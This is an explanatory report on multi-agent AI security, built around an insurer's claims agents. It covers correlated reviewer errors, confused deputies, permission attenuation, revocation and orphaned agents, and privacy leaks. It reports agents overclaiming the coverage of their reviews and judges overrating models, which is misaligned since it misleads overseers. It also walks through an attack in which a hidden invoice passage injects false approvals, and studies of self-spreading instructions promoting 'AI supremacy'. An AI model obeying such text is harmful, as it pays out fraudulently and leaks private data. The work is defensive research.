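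If the assessment agent hires a pricing agent, which then hires a data agent, the pricing agent must check the data agent's work and sign a statement about it. The assessment agent then checks the pricing agent's own work and the signed statement. The pricing agent remains accountable for the whole task and cannot blame the data agent. In long chains, the framework adds "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the principal for new authority. Because a signature does not show that the check was done well, the paper also suggests that third parties certify how agents check each other.

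Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, and they present their additions to existing protocols as illustrations. They note that A2A accepts a task marked "completed" without verification and has no standard place for a proof. Under one of their additions, both agents would agree on the required evidence, such as a signed test log, before the work starts. Gao and colleagues tested one of the framework's ingredients, measured track records, which improved the choice of agent but not the final work.

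### Two reviewers and the errors they share

If the insurer cannot verify the price estimate directly, it can have a second agent review it, and perhaps a third. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*r*

At *r* = 0 the reviewers are independent, and at *r* = 1 they miss exactly the same errors. At *r* = 0.5, 5.5% of errors get past both reviewers. The second reviewer misses only 10% of errors overall, but 55% of the errors that the first one missed.

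*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. Putting these values into the formula gives a joint miss rate of 4.5% for the average correlation and 2.4% to 6.4% for individual pairs. These rates are only a rough guide, because the models erred on about 32% of the items, and the correlation may differ when errors are rarer. Some answers counted as errors may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

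Larger panels of judges helped little. The majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli calculates that *k* judges are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. This gives 2.18 votes for the nine models, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

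Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

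The 60% is how often two models' wrong answers match on questions that both got wrong. It is different from the correlation *r* in the formula, which describes how often both models go wrong on the same question.

Suppose two agents each read the amount from every invoice, each misreads 10%, and *r* is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of invoices. If their wrong amounts match in 60% of these cases, a program that compares the two readings accepts a false amount on 3.3% of invoices and can flag the other 2.2%, where the amounts differ. If *r* were 0 and the match rate were still 60%, both would be wrong on only 1% of invoices, and the program would accept a false amount on 0.6%. The match rate doesn't matter for reviewers that can only approve or reject, because two reviewers that miss an error both approve.

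Other subjects show similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

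### Agreement that adds little evidence

Organisations often use a language model, called a judge, to grade the work of other models. Kim and colleagues found that judges scored models too high when those models were less accurate than the judge, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models that were more accurate than they were, because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own.

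In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, the judges were overconfident in every combination of judge and solver, and a preference for their own work explains only part of this. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than those of another company's model, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

Agents that never communicate can still reach a false consensus if they make the same errors. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether each task would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right.

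Conformity is a separate problem: an agent changes its answer because it has seen another agent's. The models that Gong and colleagues tested sometimes did this after reading a single draft, and the effect can build up in a discussion. If the first agent is wrong and the second follows it, the third sees the same mistake from two sources. If the third also agrees, a final vote counts one opinion three times. Gong and colleagues did not test group votes, so their results do not show how often this happens.

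A check can also go undone because every agent relies on another to do it. In the claims system, the intake agent might leave the invoice amount for the assessment agent to verify. The assessment agent treats the amount as verified because it came from the intake agent, and the payment agent treats the approval as proof that both have checked it. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) links this to social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in larger groups. Its experiment tests whether models show a similar effect when they expect to work alongside others but exchange no messages with them. This design isolates the effect of the expectation, but it cannot show how often working systems leave a check undone.

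*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a related risk in 1,200 document reviews by six models. Agents that had to work alone reported 49.9% of the planted defects. Agents that had to use sub-agents reported 69.6%, mainly because they read more of the material. But when a review was incomplete, the final report still tended to be misleading about what the agents had covered, so anyone relying on it would have no reason to open the unread files.

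### Remedies and their evidence

Using a different model for the review can help, but the reviewer's ability matters as much as who made it. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from the outside model's ability rather than from using two different models. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less certain.

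A reviewer that can edit the work may also damage it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counted how many failing programs each reviewer repaired and how many working ones it broke.

| Writer | Reviewer | Repaired | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
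| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Claude was the stronger writer. Its reviews helped Codex, but Codex achieved most of the same gain by reviewing its own drafts. Codex's reviews of Claude's drafts did more harm than good. An insurer can avoid this harm by letting the reviewer flag problems without changing the decision, although someone then has to deal with the false alarms.

In blind voting, each agent gives its answer before seeing the others' answers. This prevents conformity but does not remove errors the agents share. Kohli's nine models answered separately, but their errors still overlapped heavily. The software has to count the first answers and not let agents revise them, because Gong and colleagues found that models switched to wrong answers even after committing to their own.

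Another remedy is to assign one agent the role of dissenter. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs instead of judging whether a solution was correct, the share of failed solutions that received a confident approval fell from 72% to 45%. However, the instruction lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad solutions by almost the same amount, so GPT became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

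A reviewer also needs the source records, but a wrong draft can mislead it even when it has them. The insurer should therefore give the reviewer the invoice and the policy, and withhold the first agent's verdict until the reviewer has recorded its own.

Ordinary software can check some facts without sharing a language model's weaknesses. It can add up the invoice, compare the amount with the policy limit and confirm that the policy was active on the date of the damage. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that a check based on a different source of evidence can be worth more than another judge model, especially when a single vote decides the result. But software can't check whether the plumber needed to open the wall, because it has no reference to compare that claim with.

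Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining such checks with models of different origins and with human review, which has its own limits. It also advises treating unanimous agreement in unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign. Kohli's results support some caution, since about one in eleven of the panel's unanimous verdicts was wrong.

A second agent adds protection if it catches errors that the first one misses and its objection can stop the payment. The insurer can test this by planting errors in its own old claims. Suppose it plants errors in 200 claims and the first reviewer misses 20. A second reviewer with the same 10% miss rate would catch about 18 of these if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but only 9 if the correlation between their misses (*r*) were 0.5. The insurer should also run both reviewers on correct claims, because a second reviewer that rejects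 everything would catch all 20.

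## Permissions that pass from one agent to the next

A second reviewer can stop a wrong payment only if the payment requires its approval. In the claims system, that depends on what the payment agent accepts as permission to pay.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the insurer lets the intake agent read claims and attachments but not approve or pay them. The payment agent holds the credential for the insurer's bank account and acts on requests from the other agents. A payment can then go wrong in five steps:

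1. The plumber's invoice carries the stamp "approved for payment", which the plumber's own office put there.
2. The intake agent mistakes the stamp for the insurer's approval and writes to the payment agent, "Claim 4471 approved, pay €4,200."
3. The payment agent confirms that the message really came from the intake agent.
4. It instructs the bank to pay, using its own credential.
5. The bank finds the credential valid and transfers the money.

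Both checks gave the right answer, but the assessment agent never saw the claim. The payment agent acted as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks that authority. Norman Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the case of a compiler, a program that translates code. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) retells the case. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, which also held a billing file. A user without access to the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

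Gallo reduces the problem to four conditions: the requester lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the requester sends a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. A misread stamp is enough to cause this without an attacker, but an attacker could get the same result through prompt injection, which is text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

The payment agent had proof of who was calling (authentication), but not that anyone entitled to approve the payment had done so (authorisation). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should decide on authorisation each time an agent calls a tool, because a valid credential does not show that the action belongs to the task. The insurer would have sufficient proof if the assessment agent signed an approval naming the claim,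 the amount and the payee.

### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow the authority passed on and may never widen it. Let *A(0)* be the authority the principal grants, *S(k)* the scope allowed at step *k*, and *A(k)* the authority that remains after that step:

*A(k)* = *A(k−1)* ∩ *S(k)*

The symbol ∩ means intersection, which keeps only the permissions found in both sets. An intersection cannot add permissions, so no agent in the chain can have more than *A(0)*. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calculates an agent's authority the same way and counts only permissions that have not expired.

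Software often doesn't narrow permissions by default when one agent hands a task to another. The helpers in Anthropic's kit and the sub-agents in *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small language models, inherit their parent's tools unless a developer changes the setting.

For claim 4471, the insurer might grant four permissions: read the claim, read the policy, decide the claim, and pay up to €10,000. The chain runs from the insurer through the intake and assessment agents to the payment agent. If the intake agent may only read the claim, the formula gives:

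- Intake: *A(1)* = {read claim}
- Assessment: *A(2)* = {read claim} ∩ {read claim, read policy, decide, pay} = {read claim}
- Payment: *A(3)* = {read claim} ∩ {pay} = nothing

This prevents all payments, including correct ones, because the chain includes a read-only agent and every agent after it can also only read.

### What a requester may cause

Gallo addresses this difficulty with the example of a payment gateway, a service that moves money for online shoppers. A shopper has no authority to operate the banking system but may cause a payment from their own account. The gateway therefore acts legitimately when it uses powers that the shopper lacks. Gallo concludes that the original grant has to list what the requester may cause, not only what they may do directly.

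The insurer then needs two lists for each agent. The first contains the tools the agent may use itself, which for the intake agent still only allow reading. The second contains the actions the agent's requests may lead to, and the formula uses this second list. The permission to pay also needs a condition, "if the assessment agent has approved the claim". The intake agent can pass this condition on with the permission but can't fulfil it itself.

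| Step | Scope allowed, *S(k)* | Remaining authority, *A(k)* |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's grant | | Read claim 4471, read policy 4471, decide the claim, pay up to €10,000 if approved |
| Intake, *k* = 1 | Everything in the grant | The same |
| Assessment, *k* = 2 | Read any claim or policy, decide any claim, pay up to the claimed €4,200 if approved | Read claim 4471, read policy 4471, decide the claim, pay up to €4,200 if approved |
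| Records, *k* = 3 | Read any policy | Read policy 4471 |
| Payment, *k* = 3 | Pay any claim up to €10,000 if approved | Pay up to €4,200 on claim 4471 if approved |

The records and payment agents are both at step 3 because the assessment agent delegates to each of them. Their own permissions are broader than this claim requires, but the intersection removes the excess. If the intake agent writes directly to the payment agent, the payment fails because the approval is missing.

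The rule works only if the permissions it combines are accurate. Services may use different names for the same operation, so Gallo's model includes a translation from one agent's permissions to the next agent's. If the insurer translated "settle this claim" into "pay any amount up to €10,000", a payment of €9,000 on a €4,200 claim would satisfy the rule.

Gallo's model covers only a single line of steps, without branches such as the one at step 3 above, and it assumes some unforgeable proof that each step followed from the one before. It also leaves open when an agent may act on its own authority. The compiler was entitled to write its statistics without any user's permission, and the payment agent might have similar duties, such as correcting an earlier underpayment. If the agent misclassified the intake agent's request as one of these duties, it would escape the limits of the chain. Ordinary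 software, rather than the AI model, should therefore make that distinction.

### From identity to a check on each action

An agent first needs an identity that other systems can verify. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose giving each agent one unique identifier and a cryptographic key that proves the caller controls that identifier. They reject fixed API keys, which programs commonly use as passwords, because these keys don't identify who is using them, usually last a long time and work for anyone who copies them. Their draft also forbids giving the model access to credentials, since prompt injection could lead it to disclose them. The software around the model has to add the credentials to each request instead.

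Two systems can prove their identities to each other when they open an encrypted connection, but large organisations often place a gateway between them that ends one connection and opens another. The receiving system may then receive the gateway's identity instead of the agent's.

The next method is token exchange. A token is a digital pass that a service checks before it acts. When the assessment agent delegates a task, it presents its own token to a server, which issues a new one for the records agent. The new token can record the chain of delegation. OAuth, the family of standards that lets one application use an account in another, includes a standard for this exchange. The server must still refuse requests for broader permissions than the old token contained.

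Capability tokens build that limit into the token itself. Any holder of a macaroon, one type of capability token, can add a condition to it, but nobody can remove one. The assessment agent could add "policy 4471 only" before passing its token to the records agent. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) instead uses a central service that signs a new token only if its scope fits within the previous token's scope. Each token also contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of its predecessor. An investigator can follow the hashes back to the person who started the chain, and any later change to a token breaks the link.

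Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, so engineers bind tokens to a holder, who must prove possession of a secret key with each request. This stops a thief who lacks the key, but not a confused deputy, because the payment agent rightfully holds its token and uses it for the wrong request. Gallo proves more generally that when agents hold powers of their own, a check that ignores which request led to an action cannot rule out confused deputies. The proof follows quickly from the definitions, and Gallo reports no implementation.

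Expiry limits the damage from a stolen credential even if nobody notices the theft. Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation, the cancellation of a credential before it expires. But a ten-minute token can remain usable for up to ten minutes after the insurer withdraws permission, which is long enough to send a payment.

Revocation takes effect sooner if notice of it reaches every service that accepts the token. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that uses Shared Signals, a standard for security notices between identity systems, to destroy an agent's keys when a company's login system ends a session. Patil varies the frequency of checks with the risk. High-risk tools require a fresh authorisation for every call, medium-risk tools check at fixed intervals, and low-risk tools rely on a later audit. An agent that made four payments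 a minute could send up to 4 × 5 = 20 payments after a revocation if it checked every five minutes, but none if it checked before each payment.

All these methods depend on a check that runs outside the model when the agent acts. In the claims system, a program between the payment agent and the bank would compare the actual claim, amount and payee with the token and block any payment that did not match. The program has to cover every route to the bank, because the agent could bypass it through a single unguarded connection.

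### Four frameworks and one broker

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how much of this protection common software provides. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output. A system passes their test if, even then, the agent cannot exceed its delegated authority or use a stolen credential elsewhere, and its actions remain traceable.

They derived eight requirements from this and compared them with the defaults of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are kits for building agents, and with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The three kits met none of the requirements, while MCP's rules met one fully and five in part.

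| Requirement | Meaning | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Cryptographic proof links every delegation to a person's grant | Partial |
| Attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow authority | Absent |
| Holder binding | A stolen token does not work elsewhere | Partial |
| Short life | Credentials last no longer than necessary | Met |
| Rotation | The system replaces keys and secrets automatically | Partial |
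| Revocation | A withdrawal promptly reaches the points that check permissions | Partial |
| Audit | Tamper-evident records link each privileged action to a delegation chain | Absent |
| Outside enforcement | Software other than the model decides on access | Partial |

The researchers also considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. None of the kits prevented any of these by default. MCP partly protected against stolen tokens, because it ties each token to a particular server, but it didn't protect against the other three threats.

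The evidence behind these ratings varies. For LangGraph, Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scenario with a scripted agent instead of a live model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected code, and for MCP they read the specification. Some of the MCP ratings are uncertain because a second comparison in the same paper lists rotation and revocation as absent and audit as partial. The findings also cover only the defaults, and a developer can add the missing controls. None of the kits is presented as an authorisation system.

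Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that LangGraph and two other products by default do not recheck the actual values in each call. They also cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication and that all 119 servers tested for OAuth flaws had at least one.

Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine standards and found that none covered all eight requirements. They combined several of the techniques in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. For each delegation, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token and binds that token to the receiving agent. It also checks every call. They compared the broker with a default system they designed, in which every agent shared one broad token and the model decided what was allowed.

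All four attacks succeeded against the default system and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions under the broker, compared with all 8,100 in the default system. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

We can infer little about real systems from the comparison between 1.5 and 8,100 actions. The environment was synthetic, and the shared token allowed every action by design, so doubling the number of actions would double the apparent benefit. The more useful result is that the broker's figure depends on the task and not on the size of the environment, as the researchers stress. The rejection of forged tokens shows that the signatures worked, which is a minimum for any such system. The speed was measured on a laptop,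 and a broker on a separate server would add network delay.

One attack did succeed, in which the attacker used a stolen token while impersonating the victim's agent to the broker. The protection therefore depends on how securely the system establishes identity. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker, connected it to the four products or tested it with a live model, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the results.

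### Misuse within the permitted scope

Suppose a policyholder submits a forged invoice for €9,000 and the assessment agent accepts it as genuine. Every agent has a valid identity, every token is narrowly scoped and unexpired, and the payment is below the €10,000 limit. The payment also matches the approval, so the check before the bank lets it through. Attenuation limits which actions an agent can take, but it does not detect when a permitted action is based on false information.

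This also limits what we can conclude from the broker's success against the confused deputy. Dantuluri and Sundi include cases in which an authorised agent uses its authority in an unintended way. A broker that checks scope can stop such misuse only when the attacker's action falls outside the narrowed token's scope.

Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. The records agent is allowed to read a policyholder's file, and another agent is allowed to message repair firms, so together they can disclose the policyholder's medical details to a plumber. Tallam points out that standard authorisation software judges each request separately and cannot detect such a sequence. One rule Tallam suggests would bar an agent that has read confidential material from sending anything externally for the rest of the session. Surapani and colleagues list limiting combined effects as one of the main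 unsolved problems. The insurer's shared counter of daily payments is a simple example of such a limit, but disclosures are harder to add up than payments.

Patil tries to detect misuse with a small language model that compares the wording of each delegated task with the original instruction and flags contradictions. The model caught 1.7% of malicious tasks without special training and 88.3% after training on 190 examples. But when attackers carefully rephrased their requests, it caught only 3 of 23 (13%). Combined with checks on tool calls and outputs, it stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark without false alarms. This is encouraging, but Patil designed both the attacks and the defence.

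The insurer can limit misuse by making permissions more specific. It can take the bank account from the policy record instead of the request, allow one payment per claim, and cap the amount at the figure that separate software reads from the invoice. These measures would not expose the forged invoice, because detecting the forgery requires comparing the invoice with evidence from outside the claim.

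### Agents that keep running

Engineers call sub-agents orphans if they keep running after their orchestrator stops. Some designs allow this on purpose. In *Prime Agent* (2026), sessions keep running after the user's program disconnects, so a long task can continue after the user closes their laptop. This is dangerous if the user disconnected to stop the task.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether the stop controls in six frameworks work. The frameworks included LangGraph, CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen. Khan used small programs without a language model and recorded when each action took effect. Each framework failed to provide at least one guarantee that its controls imply.

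Some actions took effect after the framework had reported that the task was cancelled, and others after a reported timeout. In all five frameworks that can request approval before an action, a parallel action went ahead while the request was pending. An agent could ask an employee to approve a payment and send the money in the same step, before the employee could refuse. These tests concerned tool calls, but the same problem could occur when an orchestrator calls sub-agents as tools.

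The programs show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. In tests with live models, a parallel action bypassed the approval step in 215 of 1,200 runs. But on an existing customer-service benchmark, models made their changes one after another, so the gap had no consequences. Khan also found 13 public incidents that support the findings on cancellation and repeated actions. To prevent these failures, Khan built an external gate that holds each action until it has permission. When every action had to pass through the gate, it blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per change.

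Withdrawing permission during a task raises a similar problem. Suppose the assessment agent has approved claim 4471, and the payment agent has scheduled the transfer for Monday. On Sunday the insurer suspects fraud, so it cancels the task, revokes the assessment agent's token and shuts that agent down. The scheduler still sends the money on Monday, because the payment no longer depends on the task, the token or the assessment agent.

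*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) analyses how work can continue after a task is cancelled or its permissions are revoked. A cancellation message shows that a service received the request, a revoked token shows that that token no longer works, and a closed program shows that one process has ended. None of these proves that queued work and outside services have stopped or that derived tokens no longer work. Both MCP and A2A treat cancellation as an attempt and don't guarantee that the underlying work ends.

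Their solution gives each grant a version number. To withdraw the grant, the insurer raises the number, which prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under the old number. Each service that can take a consequential action then installs a "fence", a check that rejects work with the old number. In the example, the program before the bank would reject Monday's transfer. The services also have to account for messages in transit, since two services may each report an empty queue while a request is traveling between them.

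Permission is harder to withdraw from a shared agent. The records agent may serve the claims and sales departments at once, so shutting it down over one suspicious claim would interrupt legitimate work. *VERA* (2026) therefore aims to revoke a single delegation while preserving the authority an agent holds through other delegations. Zhu and Wang also let a shared agent continue, but only after the software explicitly moves its work to a grant that is still valid. Otherwise the agent could keep working on the suspicious claim under the sales department's authority.

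In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only raised the version number. It was rejected in two runs with a fence, one run after a restart and one with an outdated process. All 17 test cases gave the expected result, but none used a real outside service. If a service cannot report its state or install a fence, the method returns "indeterminate" instead of declaring the task stopped. It also does not reverse payments that went through before the fence was in place.

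Heartbeat credentials are a simpler form of protection. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme by Deochake in which a sub-agent's credential depends on regular proof that its parent is still running. If the proof stops, the credential expires after a limited period. This would stop orphaned sub-agents that need the credential for each action, but it would not stop a transfer that a bank has already accepted.

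Suspension is useful while the insurer investigates a possible problem. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority delegated to an agent from the part it may currently use. The insurer could thus block payments on claim 4471 and restore them later without issuing new tokens. Suspension is easiest when one organisation controls every agent, as in the claims system. Reid and colleagues note that organisations lose this control when their agents share an environment with those of other organisations. The insurer can refuse further requests from a repair firm's agent, but it cannot shut that agent down.

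### Where the standards stand

Several building blocks are finished standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, completed token exchange in 2020 and a widely used method of holder binding in 2023. The rules for combining them in chains of agents are still under development.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest of the proposals described here. Its authors come from six companies, including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity provider Okta. It explains how to apply existing protocols to agents and defines no new ones. By 9 September 2026, according to the draft's IETF page, a working group on software identity had adopted it and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group will work on the text, not that it has approved it. The July version sought only informational status, so publication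 in that form would not have made it a standard.

Competing proposals remain. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), a draft, combines OAuth extensions for multi-step delegation. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) lists two more drafts, by Cruz and by Fane, which use the abbreviation AAP for different designs.

At the end of August, Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that specifies, for each delegation, a narrower, short-lived token that is bound to the receiving agent and checked outside the model. The insurer can build a chain of such tokens for its own four agents, since it controls all the software. If it wants a repair firm's agent to accept the same tokens, the two companies have to agree on the format themselves.

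## Malicious instructions and private data moving between agents

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, but an outsider may still influence how it uses them. In prompt injection, the outsider puts instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or an attachment. Handoffs can also pass private data to an agent or person who should not have it. In both cases, text moves from one context to another without a reliable record of where it came from or who may see it.

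Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text. Software can mark where the insurer's instructions end and a customer's attachment begins, but the model still has to determine which parts to follow. Training makes the model more reliable at this, but it can still make mistakes.

A handoff can make malicious instructions harder to spot. The intake agent can see that an attachment came from a customer, but the assessment agent sees only another agent's summary, which looks like every other summary it receives. That summary has probably dropped any odd wording that might have seemed suspicious in the original. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that sub-agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them independently. An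 attacker also doesn't need access to the messages between agents, because the first misled agent passes the content on as part of its normal work.

### One attachment, two kinds of harm

Suppose a dishonest repair firm sends a policyholder an invoice with a hidden passage written for AI agents. The passage falsely states that a surveyor has confirmed the damage, and it includes a request for the customer's file.

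1. The policyholder, who cannot see the passage, submits the invoice. The intake agent reads the passage and treats it as part of its task.
2. The intake agent tells the assessment agent that the surveyor has confirmed the damage and the repair firm needs the file. Nothing in this message shows that both statements came from the attachment.
3. The assessment agent skips its own check of the damage and approves the claim. It also asks the records agent for the file, which it has permission to do.
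4. The records agent returns the whole file, including a note about the policyholder's health.
5. The payment agent sends the money, and the assessment agent sends the file to the repair firm.

Untrusted content has reached an agent that can approve payments, and private content has reached a company that should not have it. The final message to the policyholder, "Your claim has been approved", gives no sign of either.

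### How far a false instruction gets

Misleading an agent does not always result in a harmful action. Safin, Zisad and colleagues measured the two separately in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026). In their system, a supervisor program passes each task to a researcher, a validator that reviews it, and an executor that can change a database of emails. The researcher and validator both use Gemma 4 31B. Of the 60 test tasks, 36 were legitimate and 24 were unsafe, and the team ran the full set three times under each condition.

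In the first attack, a compromised validator forged an approval for every task. In the second, the researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval and passed a summary to the validator without naming the source. The protection was a signed token for each task and a policy check, a separate program that looks up whether the rules permit the action.

| Source of the forged approval | Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
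|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised validator | None | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | Token and policy check | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieved document | None | 0% | 59.3% |
| Retrieved document | Token and policy check | 0% | 49.1% |

Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a program that always approved, so the 100% does not measure how easily an attacker can mislead a validator. The useful result is in the second row, where the review failed every time but no unsafe action followed.

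This protection came from the policy check. When the attacker also had the secret key for signing tokens, the policy check alone still stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none. The researchers derived the main version of the policy from the same labels they used to grade the tasks, so its perfect score shows only that the software enforced the policy it had. A second version, written without the labels, gave the same protection, though it also agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, which an insurer's own rules are unlikely to do on real claims.

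The document attack caused no unsafe action even without protection, but it disrupted legitimate work. The validator treated the forged approval as suspicious and rejected about half of the legitimate tasks. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% is probably chance, since the protection acts only after the validator has approved something. An insurer whose agents refuse every suspicious claim could still lose a day's work to a batch of hostile attachments. The forged approvals were conspicuous, and Safin and colleagues warn that subtler ones could mislead the validator.

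### Instructions that spread themselves

Some malicious instructions include a request to pass them on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an agent could copy such instructions to other agents, according to *LLM agents security duality* (2026). In *Agent Smith*, also from 2024, Gu and colleagues spread a manipulated image through a simulated population of more than a million agents.

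*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them started with a planted belief and instructions to spread it. The belief counted as having spread to another agent if that agent's memory file clearly promoted it at the end. A belief in AI supremacy over people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, generally spread more easily. When the first agent could contact only one colleague, the belief seldom spread any further.

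A second experiment used a chain of pairs. The planted instructions were to carry out an action, ranging from writing an advertisement to deleting a user's files, and to pass the instruction on. After two agents exchanged messages, the software erased their contexts, so an instruction could persist only if an agent had saved it in a file. Any newly infected agent was then paired with a new partner.

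The first agent infected its partner in 61% of meetings. After that, the success rate depended on where the agent had saved the instruction. It was 55% for agents that saved it in the file that the software loads into their own standing instructions, and 17% for those that used an ordinary file, mostly because they never brought it up again. Since 88% of infected agents used the first kind of file, the average was

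0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

Papadopoulos and colleagues note that a malicious instruction tends to spread exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infection per meeting. If *p* is 0.5, the threshold is two meetings. An organisation can lower *p* considerably by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions.

These rates apply to instructions that the researchers had refined over many rounds, mainly against Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, but GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Haiku. An attempt to make a version that extracts secrets failed on Haiku and had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. The same methods failed on a local copy of a social network for agents, where other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no evidence of very successful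 spread on Moltbook, the real network it imitated. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

Agents also accepted fewer instructions when the software presented their setting as social media. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all spread, even after the researchers tried to refine the instructions against it. The warning describes a recognisable pattern, a message with a request to copy it. A wrong answer has no such pattern, and neither does a false statement about a surveyor. This may explain why Gong and colleagues found that the label "unverified tool output" did not protect models from wrong answers.

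Agents' messages may not reveal which agents have accepted a false claim. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) compared agents' public statements in discussions with the answers they gave privately. By the end, between 31% and 76% of the private answers had moved to the attackers' claim, depending on the model. About 80% of this change had occurred by the fourth round. The transcripts revealed only about a third of the turns in which an agent held the false belief. An insurer that reads its agents' messages after an insurance claim closes may therefore find the problem late or not at all.

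### Several people in one context

Private data can leak without an attacker. Suppose a burst pipe damages two flats, and the records agent handles both claims in one conversation. One owner's file mentions an illness that delayed the repair. When the other owner asks why the work took so long, the agent may mention the illness because that file is in its context.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to training. Models learn from conversations with a single user, and the usual message format has one "user" role. When several people share an agent, the software puts all their messages under that role, labeled by name, so the model has no separate record of who may see what. Training also usually combines people's preferences into one score, even though an answer that helps one person may disclose another's secret.

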